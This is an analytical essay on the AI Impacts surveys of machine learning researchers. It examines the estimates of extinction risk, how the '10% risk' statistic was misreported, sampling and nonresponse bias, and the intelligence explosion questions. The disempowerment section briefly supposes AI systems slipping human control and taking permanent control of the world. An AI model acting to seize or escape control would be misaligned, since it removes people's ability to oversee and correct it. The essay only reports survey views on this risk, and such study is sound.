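In 2022 AI Impacts asked some respondents directly how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something comparable. The median answer was 5% for one wording and, oddly, 10% for the other, which described a narrower risk.

### One catastrophe, two causes

The impact question did not specify how bad an "extremely bad" outcome had to be, so Grace added two questions that explicitly mentioned human extinction. She wanted to know whether respondents had been "catastrophizing merely disastrous AI outcomes".

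AI Impacts added two questions to the 2022 survey about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The cause was "future AI advances" in one question and "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" in the other. Each question went to a different random group of respondents.

Unlike the impact question, the two extinction questions did not tell respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist, so the answers are unconditional forecasts. Respondents also typed a single number instead of dividing 100% among five outcomes. Neither question specified a time period, but in 2023 the surveyors added a third version that asked about the next 100 years.

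Grace and colleagues report these results. The standard deviation measures how widely the answers vary around the mean, and the last column shows how many percentage points the middle half of the answers covers.

| Cause named in the question | Year | Answers | Median | Mean | Standard deviation | Width of middle half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | 22.1 | 19 |
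| Inability to control AI | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | 26.2 | 29 |
| AI advances | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 23 | 19 |
| Inability to control AI | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 26 | 29 |
| AI advances, within 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 22.2 | 19.9 |

The means are two to three times the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high answers. The last column gives the width of the range containing the middle half of the answers. For AI advances, this range is 19 percentage points wide. It must start between 0% and the median of 5%, so it must end between 19% and 24%, which means about a quarter of respondents gave a chance of roughly 20% or more. By the same reasoning, about a quarter gave a chance of 29% or more for inability to control AI.

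Between 2022 and 2023 the means for both questions moved by about one point or less, which is well within the range expected by chance. ChatGPT's release and a year of public argument about AI risk had no visible effect on them. But the questions received only 149 and 162 answers in 2022, so a real shift of three points could easily have gone unnoticed.

### Whether chance explains the order

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could end humanity. Somebody might also use an obedient AI to design a weapon that kills everyone. Extinction from AI advances must therefore be at least as likely as extinction from loss of control, yet respondents gave extinction from loss of control a higher median and mean probability.

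AI Impacts suggested two explanations on the survey's web page. One was chance, since different people answered the two questions and one group may have included more worried researchers. The other was the representativeness heuristic, the tendency to judge a specific, vivid story as more likely than a vague one.

The published figures allow a test of the first. The standard error of a group's mean measures how much the mean would vary from one random sample to another. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of answers. In 2022 it was 22.1/√149, or 1.8 points, for AI advances and 26.2/√162, or 2.1 points, for inability to control AI. The standard error of the gap between the two means is √(1.8² + 2.1²), or about 2.7 points.

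The gap was 4.8 points, or 1.75 standard errors. If the two questions had the same true mean, random assignment would produce a gap at least this large in this direction about 4% of the time. That is unlikely but quite possible, especially since people noticed the odd order only after seeing the results.

The 2023 survey was a fairer test, because by then the order was a specific prediction that new data could contradict. The same order appeared again, with a gap of 3.2 points and a standard error of about 1.2. Chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. Weighting the two years by their precision gives a combined gap of about 3.5 points with a standard error of 1.1, which chance would produce less than once in a thousand times. Something about the wording therefore probably raised the answers.

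### Why the medians exaggerate the gap

A median of 10% sounds like twice the concern of a median of 5%, but the two groups were much closer than that. In 2023, according to Grace and colleagues, 47% of respondents gave AI advances at least a 10% chance of causing extinction or comparable disempowerment, and 51% gave inability to control AI at least a 10% chance. (The text of the paper says "greater than 10%", but the chart says "10% or higher". The chart must be right, because if 51% had answered above 10%, the median would also have been above 10%.)

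As with the impact question, many answers are exactly 5% or 10%, so a few people can determine which of these is the median. In 2023, about 340 of the 661 people asked about inability to control AI gave at least 10%, and a median of 10% required 331. If ten of them had answered 5% instead of 10%, the median would have been 5%.

The 2022 groups were far smaller, so their medians were even less stable. Suppose that 49% of all researchers would answer at least 10% to either question, and that everyone near the middle answers 5% or 10%. Random groups of 149 and 162 researchers would then have medians of 5% and 10%, respectively, about one time in five. Grace made the same point in 2022, writing that the median was "quite near the divide between 5% and 10%".

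The usual advice about medians can mislead here, because a few answers can move a median a long way when it falls at the edge of a large cluster of identical answers. In the comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, which presents a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity, one reader points out that rounding can make a median look very precise, because many identical answers surround it. That is true when the median falls in the middle of a large cluster.

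The same caution applies to comparisons between groups of researchers. The median was 10% for people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates and 5% for those who had studied in North America or Europe. The two groups might differ greatly in opinion, or the shares who answered 10% might differ by only a few percentage points. Academics and people in industry both had a median of 5%.

The means and the wider spread of answers about inability to control AI are therefore better evidence of a real gap than the medians are. The average answer to the narrower question was only about a fifth higher.

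### A vivid story or a different question

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in a well-known experiment that a story can make an event seem more probable. They asked one group how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than a thousand people, and another how likely it was that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood. The second group gave higher estimates, even though any flood caused by the earthquake would also count as a flood in North America.

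The question about "future AI advances" leaves respondents to work out how an advance could end humanity. The question about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" supplies a cause, which could make extinction easier to imagine for someone who had never thought about the subject.

The 100-year version fits this explanation. Its deadline also makes the event narrower, but adds no detail about how extinction would happen. The mean answer was 14.4% with the deadline and 16.2% without it, and a narrower event should get the lower number. The gap is only about 1.7 standard errors, so this is weak support.

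Respondents may also have read the question about control in a way that makes a higher answer reasonable. AI Impacts asked about "human inability to control" AI, and a hurried reader could take the inability for granted and estimate only the chance that it would end in catastrophe. For example, someone who thinks there is a 40% chance that humans lose control, and a 30% chance of catastrophe if they do, should answer 12%, but would answer 30% if they took the loss of control for granted.

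Others may have read "AI advances" too narrowly. If a laboratory builds a powerful system and then fails to supervise it, a respondent might blame the people rather than the advance. AI Impacts clearly meant the broader question to include such a case, but did not say so.

AI Impacts could distinguish between these explanations by asking another group about extinction from people deliberately misusing AI. That scenario is equally vivid but doesn't assume that humans have lost control. If this group also gave higher probabilities than the group asked the general question, the representativeness heuristic would seem the better explanation.

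*is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites the two extinction questions as a sign that experts "aren't thinking carefully", because small changes of wording produced "vastly different responses". That criticism fits the post's other example, the gap of decades between the forecasts for HLMI and full automation of labor (FAOL), but it is too strong for the extinction questions, where the gap was three to five points. Each respondent saw only one of those questions, so none contradicted themselves, and a researcher with a careful, consistent view could have answered either one.

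### What counts as disempowerment

AI Impacts included disempowerment because it was interested in any outcome that would effectively end humanity, whether or not everyone died. One such outcome would be machines taking permanent control of the world and keeping some people alive without any say in their future.

Because of the broader wording, nobody can tell how much of a 5% answer refers to literal extinction. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace lists this among the survey's most serious limitations and thinks the share may be low. Some respondents used the comment boxes to describe risks other than extinction, and in her experience AI researchers often express more concern about other problems. She adds that "extinction" and "disempowerment" may bring different causes to mind. Shortening the result to "a 5% chance of extinction" may therefore change its meaning considerably.

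The question also leaves unclear how bad the disempowerment has to be for the people living through it. Suppose a respondent expects humans to willingly hand over government and business to AI forever and live comfortably afterwards. That might count as permanent and severe disempowerment, yet the respondent could call it "on balance good" when answering the impact question.

Such readings may help explain another inconsistency. If extinction and comparable disempowerment are only some of the possible "extremely bad" outcomes, they should get a lower probability than the whole category. In 2022 the mean for "extremely bad" was 14%, slightly below the means for both extinction questions. In 2023 it was 9%, while the mean for extinction or disempowerment from AI advances was 16.2%. Nearly everyone in 2023 answered the impact question and one of the extinction questions, so differences between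 the groups who answered each question can't explain much of the 2023 gap.

Respondents answered the impact question on the assumption that HLMI would exist. This should have made their answers higher, since HLMI presumably poses more risk if it is certain to exist than if it might not.

Part of the difference may come from the number of answer boxes. A person with no idea what to expect could reasonably put 20% in each of the impact question's five boxes. The same person might write 50% when given one box for a catastrophe that either happens or doesn't. The format can also have some effect on people who have a better idea of what to expect.

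Grace and colleagues note that the medians for the extinction questions are close to the 5% median for "extremely bad", and suggest that most of the extremely bad outcomes people imagined involved extinction or comparable disempowerment. The 2023 means, however, are not close. The results support the weaker conclusion that researchers were not thinking only of lesser disasters when they answered the vaguer question, because they did not give lower numbers when asked about an explicit catastrophe. An analyst could learn more by comparing each person's two answers in the public data.

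A survey can avoid some of this ambiguity by asking about different catastrophes separately. The economist Ezra Karger and his colleagues did this in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 and overlapped with the AI Impacts survey. Karger explains in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that they split the subject into extinction and catastrophe. The median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction, from all causes, not just AI. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, gave 9% and 1%.

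These catastrophes did not have to be permanent, so the ratios can't be applied to AI Impacts' combined question. The ratios do show how much an estimate can fall when a question is restricted to extinction. The tournament's AI experts gave a median of 3% for extinction caused by AI by 2100, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5% to 10%, which is compatible with the survey's 5%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%.

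### Percentages and odds

People who type "5%" may not believe the risk is anywhere near that size. Karger and colleagues tested this on college graduates as part of the same project. When they asked for a percentage, the median estimate of the risk of human extinction was 5%. They gave other participants examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median in that group was about 1 in 15 million, which is lower by a factor of 750,000.

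The experiment changed both the examples and the form of the answer, so it can't show which mattered more. Some readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement thought that odds alone would lower the estimates, because people see long odds in lotteries and percentages in elections. Others thought that the examples, a list of very rare events, had pulled the answers down. One reader proposed repeating the test with common events, such as a coin landing tails, written as odds.

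Grace gives several reasons to doubt that the effect matters much for AI researchers. A person who believes the risk is 0.0001% but feels obliged to type a whole number would naturally choose 0% or 1%, not 5%. If 5% really means less than 1%, it also isn't clear what the people who typed 10% or 50% meant. She adds that, to her knowledge, researchers have observed the effect only once, and that nobody has shown that the answers in odds are more accurate.

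Her argument about whole numbers deals with rounding, but the experiment suggests that people with no firm estimate may choose a number that seems low on whatever scale they are given. On a scale from 0 to 100, that number could well be 5. The college graduates' median was 5% when they answered in percentages, the same as the researchers' median for AI advances.

Some respondents may have entered the lowest number that came to mind, which could make the median far too high. As with the impact question, this would not explain answers as high as 20%, so there would still be evidence that a substantial minority was seriously worried.

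Grace's last argument is that respondents who had thought more about the subject gave higher estimates. Those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 9% for extinction or disempowerment, while those who had thought little gave 5%. People who think about AI risk for longer come across other unlikely dangers, so if comparing AI with those dangers lowered estimates, theirs should have been lower. This counts against the idea that a little reflection would lower the estimates. But worry may have led some of them to think about the subject, so the comparison can't show how reflection would change the average researcher's estimate.

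AI researchers are probably less easily swayed than the public because they work with probabilities. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, expected the tournament's experts to be less affected because most had already formed a view. But even a much weaker effect would matter. If odds and examples lowered researchers' answers by a factor of only 100, a median of 5% would become 0.05%.

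The employee also said in 2023 that the institute was working on how people forecast low probabilities, a subject with very little research. Grace still knew of only the one result when she wrote the FAQ in 2025. AI Impacts could test the effect on its own respondents by asking a random half of them for odds and giving them a mix of common and rare events as examples.

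## The claim that half of AI researchers see a 10% risk of extinction

In the spring of 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the survey reached a far larger audience through the claim that half of AI researchers believe there is at least a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction. This was close to a real result, but it generalized from the answers of 162 people to the whole field.

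### How the claim spread

Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, and Aza Raskin co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, which warns about the social harms of new technology. In early 2023 they presented a talk called "The AI Dilemma" to heads of institutions and media organisations in New York, Washington and San Francisco. In a version given before GPT-4 launched, they cited a statistic that had surprised Harris. Harris said that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction caused by "our inability to control AI". He then asked the audience whether they would board a plane if half of the engineers who made it thought there was a 10% chance that it would go down with everybody on board.

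On 24 March the Center for Humane Technology published the talk as a podcast, *The AI Dilemma* (2023), and put the statistic first among the "major takeaways" on the podcast's page. Harris and Raskin also used it in a New York Times essay written with the historian Yuval Noah Harari, which referred to "over 700 top academics". Sundin (2023) quotes and disputes that phrase in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*. In Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*, the communications researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt called for the newspaper to correct the essay, and quotes the claim as "a 10 percent or greater chance" of extinction from "future AI systems". In Time magazine, the physicist Max Tegmark wrote that "half of AI researchers" put the chance of AI "causing human extinction" at 10% or more.

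The NBC presenter Lester Holt described the result more carefully in an interview with Harris and Raskin, transcribed in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Video Link*. He accurately said that "nearly half" of the researchers in a recent survey saw at least a 10% chance of "an extremely bad outcome like human extinction". Within a few seconds, Raskin replied with the plane comparison, which exaggerated the result by changing "nearly half" to 50% and the bad outcome to a crash that kills everyone.

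The table matches each statement with the survey question closest to its wording.

| Statement | Closest question | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harris and Raskin's talk | Extinction or disempowerment from inability to control AI | 162 | Median 10% |
| New York Times essay | Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 149 | Median 5% |
| Tegmark in Time | Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 149 | Median 5% |
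| Holt on NBC | Impact question | 559 | 48% gave an extremely bad outcome at least 10% |

The essay and Tegmark's article combined the result of one question with the wording of another. The phrases "future AI systems" and "AI causing human extinction" describe the broader question, because neither limits the danger to loss of control. The median answer to that question was 5%, so at least 75 of the 149 people who answered it said 5% or less, and fewer than half said 10% or more.

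The two articles' claim is partly defensible, because the general risk of extinction includes the risk from loss of control and so can't logically be lower. But the people who were asked about the general risk tended to give lower estimates, and their answers are better evidence of how researchers see that risk than an inference from another group's answers.

### The fact-checks

Melanie Mitchell, a computer science professor, checked the claim in spring 2023, and Mathias Sundin checked it for the website Warp News on 9 May. Both traced it to the 162 people AI Impacts had asked about human inability to control AI. Techdirt quotes Mitchell as writing that only "81 people estimated the probability as 10% or higher", and Sundin gives the same number.

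The figure of 81 people, exactly half of the 162 who answered, is probably slightly too low. The median answer was 10%, and with 162 answers the median is the average of the 81st and 82nd in order of size. If exactly 81 people had answered 10% or more, the 81st answer would have been below 10% and the 82nd above 10% by the same amount. Since 10% was such a common answer, both middle answers were much more likely to be 10%, in which case at least 82 people answered 10% or more. "Half" was therefore a fair description of this group, but it was a mistake to apply it to all AI researchers.

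Sundin also accused Harris, Tegmark and Harari of choosing the most frightening result. The broader extinction question had a median half as high, and the impact question covered good outcomes as well as bad ones. Sundin counted 110 people, or 20%, who gave an extremely good outcome at least a 50% chance, compared with 50 who gave an extremely bad outcome at least that chance. The complaint about selection is reasonable, but it doesn't make the worrying result wrong, since the same person can be both hopeful and worried.

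The fact-check also has flaws. One heading gives the claim as "Half of AI researchers believe AI will kill us", which is far stronger than anything Harris or Tegmark said. Its title denies that half of AI researchers see a 10% risk, but if the survey is too weak to establish that claim, it can't refute it either.

Sundin objects to the plane comparison because no plane exists yet. In his view, asking researchers about the dangers of superintelligent AI is like asking the Wright brothers about the risks of a jumbo jet. That is a good reason to distrust the 10% figure, but the lack of a design is hardly a reason to feel safe. The plane comparison also suggests that the respondents had knowledge they lacked. Aircraft engineers can estimate the risk of a crash from test flights and the records of earlier planes, but AI researchers have no such record for extinction.

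The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI* reports that after one presentation, the journalist Kara Swisher told Harris that the figure came from a single question with "around 150 responses" in a survey without peer review. Harris answered, "Don't trust one survey." Swisher was right at the time. The 2022 results have since passed peer review, but the figure still comes from the same responses to that one question.

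### Why 162 answers do not mean a 4% response rate

Sundin's main argument is that the question had a "response rate of 4 percent", because 162 of the 4,271 people AI Impacts contacted answered it. The arithmetic is correct, but the result is not a response rate, because AI Impacts didn't ask most of the people who took the survey this question.

In the AI Impacts FAQ of October 2025, her fullest reply to critics, Grace explains that the surveyors sent most questions to between 5% and 50% of respondents so that they could ask more questions. She points out that this lowers Sundin's "response rate" even if nobody refuses to answer. For example, if a pollster recruits 738 people and randomly assigns questions to them, doubling the number of questions and halving the size of each group cuts that rate in half.

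Her evidence that respondents did not skip questions comes from the 2023 survey. On average, 96% of the people who saw a normal question answered it, and the most skipped question was answered by 90%. All but a few respondents also answered one of the three versions of the extinction question. That was not true in 2022, when AI Impacts gave the extinction questions to only some participants, and 311 of the 738 respondents (42%) answered one of the two versions.

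Only 536 people reached the end of the 2022 survey, so some of the others had left before they could be asked. A fairer response rate for questions near the end is 536 out of 4,271, or about 13%. That is three times Sundin's figure, but lower than the 17% for the whole survey.

The small group makes the result less precise. The margin of error is about eight percentage points, so the share among everyone willing to take the survey could plausibly be between 42% and 58%.

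Weiss-Blatt found it "quite a stretch" to let 81 people stand for half of a field with hundreds of thousands of researchers. The size of the field matters little, because a random sample of 162 is almost exactly as precise for a population of 300,000 as for one of 5,000. The more important problem is that the sample was not randomly selected from the population the claim describes.

### From respondents to AI researchers

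AI Impacts surveyed authors from two machine learning conferences in a single year. The authors included students, so it was wrong to call them "top academics". The term "AI researchers" also includes many people the survey could not have reached, because researchers who publish only on robotics, language or the ethics of AI often do so elsewhere.

AI Impacts widened the survey to six venues in 2023, and Grace notes in the AI Impacts FAQ that the answers on extinction stayed similar. This is some indirect evidence that the choice of two conferences had not produced the 2022 results, though a real change in opinion during an eventful year could have cancelled out a difference between venues. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, points out in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the wider survey still left out the main conferences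 on AI and ethics.

A separate 2022 survey, cited by Grace and colleagues, suggests that the answer could differ in other parts of the field. It polled authors at computational linguistics conferences, who study how computers process language. Of the 327 who took part, 36% agreed it was plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. People who see a 10% chance of extinction would presumably call a lesser catastrophe plausible, so one might expect at least half to agree if language researchers thought like the respondents in Harris's statistic. But the linguistics question was limited to this century and to decisions made by AI, and about 5% of the target group answered it. The gap is a reason to be cautious about the phrase "AI researchers", but it doesn't measure how far other researchers disagree.

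### Whether worried people answered more often

The most serious objection is that 83% of the people AI Impacts contacted did not answer. Random assignment cannot correct for this, because it only divides up those who took part. If worried researchers were more willing to take the survey, every random group would contain too many of them.

Of the respondents, 48% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. The table shows what that share would be among all the researchers contacted if people with that view had been more or less likely to respond than the rest.

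| Likelihood of answering, compared with other researchers | Share giving at least 10% among everyone contacted |
|---|---|
| 0.8 times | 54% |
| The same | 48% |
| 1.25 times | 42% |
| 1.5 times | 38% |
| Twice | 32% |
| Three times | 24% |

In the "twice" row, about 26% of the worried researchers and 13% of the others would have answered, which is consistent with the overall response rate of 17%. The response rate alone can't rule this out, so any argument against a large bias has to rely on what is known about the participants and how they were invited.

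Grace first defends the survey in the AI Impacts FAQ by arguing that most people invited did not know what it would ask. The invitation did not mention risk. In 2023, about 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any. They could see at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. People who never opened the survey could only guess its subject from the sender, and the sender's logos and affiliations made no systematic difference in Grace's informal 2022 trial.

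She also argues that if many people had avoided the survey because they disliked questions about extinction, others would have quit when they reached those questions, and hardly anyone did in 2023. This argument has little force for 2022, when more than a quarter of respondents did not finish the survey.

Some researchers do refuse to take the survey because of their opinions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he read the 2023 questions and declined. He objected that many of them, "as in previous years", took the perspective of people who fear an AI catastrophe. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, had similar objections but took part, and later regretted it.

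To find out how common such refusals are, Grace asked people who declined the 2024 survey for their reasons. Only 12 replied, and two said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research. She suggests that something like 10% of non-respondents might have refused for this reason, though she doubts it is that many, and she expects the effect to be small. If 10% of the non-respondents in 2022 had refused for this reason and would all have given less than a 10% chance, and everyone else resembled the respondents, the 48% would fall only to 44%.

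Besides some people refusing to answer, worried people may have been unusually keen to do so. Grace accepts that AI safety researchers probably take part more often, and says that a few people wrote to check that colleagues had received an invitation. But few respondents are safety researchers, since almost all of them would be among the 10% of 2023 respondents who had given the subject "a great deal" of thought.

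Her best evidence is a 2023 analysis of only those respondents who had given the subject "a little" thought or "very little", meaning that it had come up in conversation a few times at most. Fear of extinction is unlikely to have led these people to spend 15 minutes on a survey, and few would have recognised the surveyors. With the three versions of the question combined, their median for extinction or comparable disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents.

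This test makes it very unlikely that the 5% median came from people already worried about AI risk. But it doesn't support the public claim, which requires a median of at least 10%. The median among people who had thought little about the subject was 5%, so no more than half of them answered above 5%. The test also can't detect bias from people who enjoy speculating about the future, who may be more willing to take such a survey and to entertain extreme outcomes even if they have never thought about AI risk before.

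A bias smaller than the "massive" kind Grace argues against would be enough to change the headline median. On the 2023 impact question, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If these respondents had been 1.4 times as likely to take part as other researchers, the true share would be 50%, and any larger difference would push the median below 5%.

The known differences between groups do not all suggest that the survey exaggerated concern. In 2023, people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were 84% as likely to respond as the average researcher, and those who did respond had a higher median estimate for extinction, so more answers from them would have raised the overall figures. Women responded at about 66% of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the researchers contacted, so the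 effect on the results must be small.

Most of this evidence supports the 2022 figures only indirectly. The 2022 and 2023 surveys used similar invitations and almost the same questions, so a bias that was small in 2023 was probably not huge in 2022. But the 2023 survey recruited from more venues and had far fewer participants drop out.

All of this evidence is consistent with a true share anywhere from 30% to about 50%. Grace says in the FAQ that even uncertain guesses are useful because people have often assumed that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction. Even the 24% in the last row of the table would be enough to disprove that assumption.

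### What the 2022 answers allow one to say

The most accurate one-sentence statement is probably this:

In summer 2022, 559 machine learning researchers answered a question about how machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people would affect humanity in the long run, assuming such machines will exist at some point. Of these researchers, 48% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

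"In summer 2022" matters because the share was ten points lower the following year. "48%" is better than "half" because it is the published result, and it is based on 559 answers, which makes it more reliable than the figure based on 162. "Machine learning researchers" is narrower than "AI researchers" and fits the two conferences surveyed. "Who answered" matters because most of the people contacted did not answer.

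"Gave at least a 10% chance" is more accurate than "believe", which can sound like a prediction. A person who answers 10% thinks there is a 90% chance the outcome won't be extremely bad. "At least" is necessary because the group includes people who answered 50% or more.

The description of the machines and the words "if they ever exist" keep the assumption that AI Impacts asked respondents to make. Dietterich told Scientific American that not every researcher assumes such machines will be built. The phrase "in the long run" shows that the question had no deadline.

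An accurate summary puts "extremely bad" before "extinction", because "extremely bad" was the category and extinction was only AI Impacts' example. A writer who wants to put extinction first can use the question about loss of control instead. That sentence should say that about half of 162 respondents gave at least a 10% chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and that the median was only 5% when AI Impacts asked about AI advances in general.

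The full statement is too long for most headlines. A shorter version is that nearly half of the machine learning researchers who answered a 2022 survey gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome from advanced AI, such as human extinction. This leaves out the assumption that advanced AI will exist, but it is accurate about who answered and what they said, and very close to what Holt said on NBC.

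## Intelligence explosion, the causes of progress and safety research

In 2022, AI Impacts repeated its 2016 questions about what would follow high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), what had driven AI progress so far, and how much society should prioritise AI safety. Respondents' views on a sudden acceleration after HLMI hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, but their support for safety research grew a great deal.

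### The argument for an intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion is a runaway acceleration in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. AI Impacts asked respondents to choose how likely it was that the following argument was "broadly correct": If AI does nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI. This loop could make technology advance more than ten times as fast in under five years.

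| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | 2016 survey | 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 25% | 20% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 26% |
| About even (41–60%) | 22% | 21% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 26% |
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 7% |

The share of respondents who gave the argument at least an "about even" chance rose from 51% to 54%. With 232 answers in 2016 and 386 in 2022, a three-point change could easily be due to chance.

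Only 33% of researchers called the argument likely or quite likely, while 46% called it unlikely or quite unlikely. The 54% figure also includes those who answered "about even", a range that starts at 41%, so it doesn't show that most researchers believed the argument. The average answer, using the midpoint of each range, was about 45% in 2022, compared with 44% in 2016.

Fewer people chose either of the most extreme answers in 2022, and more chose "likely". The median answer was "about even" in both surveys, but it was nearly lower in 2016, when 49% chose one of the two lower answers.

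Someone could also accept the argument without predicting an explosion, because the argument is only that the feedback loop "could" have this effect. Grace and colleagues go further in a chart caption, describing the answers as beliefs about whether progress becomes ten times faster within five years of HLMI. The question doesn't mention HLMI, and its five years are how long the feedback loop takes. The chart's labels are also reversed, with "quite likely" next to 0–20%.

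### Two years and thirty years after HLMI

Two other questions did ask for forecasts. Respondents had to assume that HLMI would exist at some point, so their answers don't depend on when they expected it.

| Median chance, assuming HLMI exists | 2016 survey | 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Technological progress dramatically faster within 2 years | 20% | 20% |
| Technological progress dramatically faster within 30 years | 80% | 80% |
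| Machines vastly better than people at all professions within 2 years | 10% | 10% |
| Machines vastly better than people at all professions within 30 years | 50% | 60% |

AI Impacts gave a tenfold increase in the rate of progress as its example of "dramatically" faster. Grace and colleagues list between 213 and 225 answers to each question in 2016, fewer than in 2022. The 2023 medians were the same as those of 2022, even though ChatGPT had come out in between.

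Respondents disagreed widely despite these steady medians. In 2016, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 5% to 50% for a dramatic speed-up within two years, and from 1% to 25% for vastly better machines.

In 2017, Grace and colleagues summarised the results by calling explosive progress "possible but improbable". That fits the median answer of a 20% chance of a dramatic speed-up within two years, but the median for 30 years was 80%. A smooth curve through these two medians gives a chance of roughly one in three within five years. The typical researcher therefore expected machines to dramatically speed up technological progress, but probably over a decade or more.

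Respondents considered a dramatic speed-up within 30 years more likely than machines vastly better than people. These answers are consistent, because huge numbers of machines with roughly human ability could also speed up research.

The 60% is harder to explain. AI Impacts defined "vastly better" as "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper", so a machine that does a person's work for a thousandth of the cost would count. The 2016 survey also told respondents that the cost of computing hardware had fallen by a factor of 20 in ten years. If that continued for 30 years after HLMI, the same computation would cost 8,000 times less. Anyone who expected this should have answered close to 100%. Many respondents must have expected hardware costs to fall much more slowly, or overlooked the words "or vastly cheaper".

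### What had driven progress in AI

How fast AI could improve itself depends partly on what limits progress. AI Impacts asked some respondents how much less progress there would have been if one input to AI research had grown more slowly or been scarcer. The 2016 medians are from AI Impacts' page on that survey, and the 2022 medians are from its later page.

| Imagined change | Median loss of progress, 2016 | Median loss of progress, 2022 |
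|---|---|---|
| Half as much researcher effort | 30% | 25% |
| Hardware costs fall by a factor of 5 instead of 20 | 50% | 60% |
| Half as much work on training data | 40% | 50% |
| Half as much funding | 40% | 35% |
| Half as much progress in algorithms | 50% | 50% |

The losses can't meaningfully be added up (the 2022 medians total 220%), because the inputs overlap. Funding pays for researchers, hardware and data, and researchers produce the new algorithms.

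Hardware has the largest figure, but its question used a different scale. In it, costs fall fivefold instead of 20-fold, which is "around half as far on a log scale" (about 2.3 halvings instead of 4.3). By the end of the period, a given budget would have bought a quarter as much computing as it really did. In the question about researchers, their effort was half the real level throughout the decade.

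How much this matters depends on which years' hardware counted most. Halfway through the period, a budget would have bought about half as much computing as it did, so the two questions are roughly comparable if every year mattered equally. But if progress depended mainly on the latest hardware, respondents were judging the loss of three quarters of the computing, which is two halvings. Two halvings leave 40% of progress, so if each removes the same share, one leaves about 63% (the square root of 0.4), a loss of 37%. That is close to the 35% for funding and below the 50% for data and algorithms.

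The sample answers printed with the questions may also have influenced respondents. AI Impacts gave 75 and 20 as examples for hardware, 50 and 20 for researchers, and only 20 for the other three inputs. Hardware, which had the highest example, also had the highest median in 2022. The examples were the same in 2016, so they can't explain the changes since then.

The medians suggest that researchers had come to give more weight to computing and data, and less to people and money. But each 2016 median comes from only 59 to 71 answers, so changes of five or ten points could be chance. The hardware question also changed, from describing the fall in costs "over the last 10 years" in 2016, according to AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, to "over the last n years" in 2022. Grace and colleagues say they framed the question this way to match previous surveys, which is true of the log scale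 but not of the "n". Respondents in 2022 had to guess how long the period was, and a longer period would have contained more progress that could have been lost.

Some people probably misunderstood these questions. Grace and colleagues found many more answers of 0% and 100% than they expected. An answer of 100% to the question about researchers means that with half as many researchers, there would have been no progress at all. Some respondents may have thought the question asked how much progress would remain.

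In their preprint, Grace and colleagues argued that the fairly even 2023 answers count against the common view that cheap computing is the main driver of AI progress. The corresponding passage in the journal version omits this argument, which seems wise given the different scale for hardware and the likely misunderstandings.

### What the answer about researchers implies for an explosion

The estimate for researcher effort is directly relevant to the intelligence explosion, because AI that does research would in effect multiply the number of researchers. Under the 2022 median, halving researcher effort leaves 75% of progress. If every halving had the same effect, each doubling would make progress 1.33 times as fast (1 divided by 0.75). A tenfold speed-up would then take about eight doublings, or roughly 250 times as much research effort. Under the 2016 median, a 30% loss of progress per halving,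 it would take roughly 90 times as much.

This is only an illustration, because respondents judged a halving and may have had no opinion about a 250-fold increase. It also holds the other inputs fixed, although AI researchers might design better chips and produce more data. Still, the result helps explain how someone could doubt that more researchers make much difference and yet take the explosion argument seriously. Nobody can hire 250 times as many human researchers, but a company with enough computing power could run that many copies of a program.

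### Whether progress had sped up

AI Impacts asked another group which area of AI they had worked in longest, and whether progress there had been faster in the first or second half of their time in it.

| Faster progress in own area | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half | 67% | 56% | 60% |
| First half | 10% | 18% | 17% |

The rest answered "about the same". Grace and colleagues take the majorities for the second half as a sign that AI progress has accelerated over respondents' careers.

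The fall from 67% to 56% doesn't mean that researchers thought progress had slowed. They were comparing two recent periods, so someone whose area had advanced at a fast but steady pace would answer "about the same". The median time in the field was six years in 2016, and the median time in the area was five years in 2023, so a typical respondent was comparing the last two or three years with the two or three before them. The 2016 and 2022 respondents were therefore mostly judging different years.

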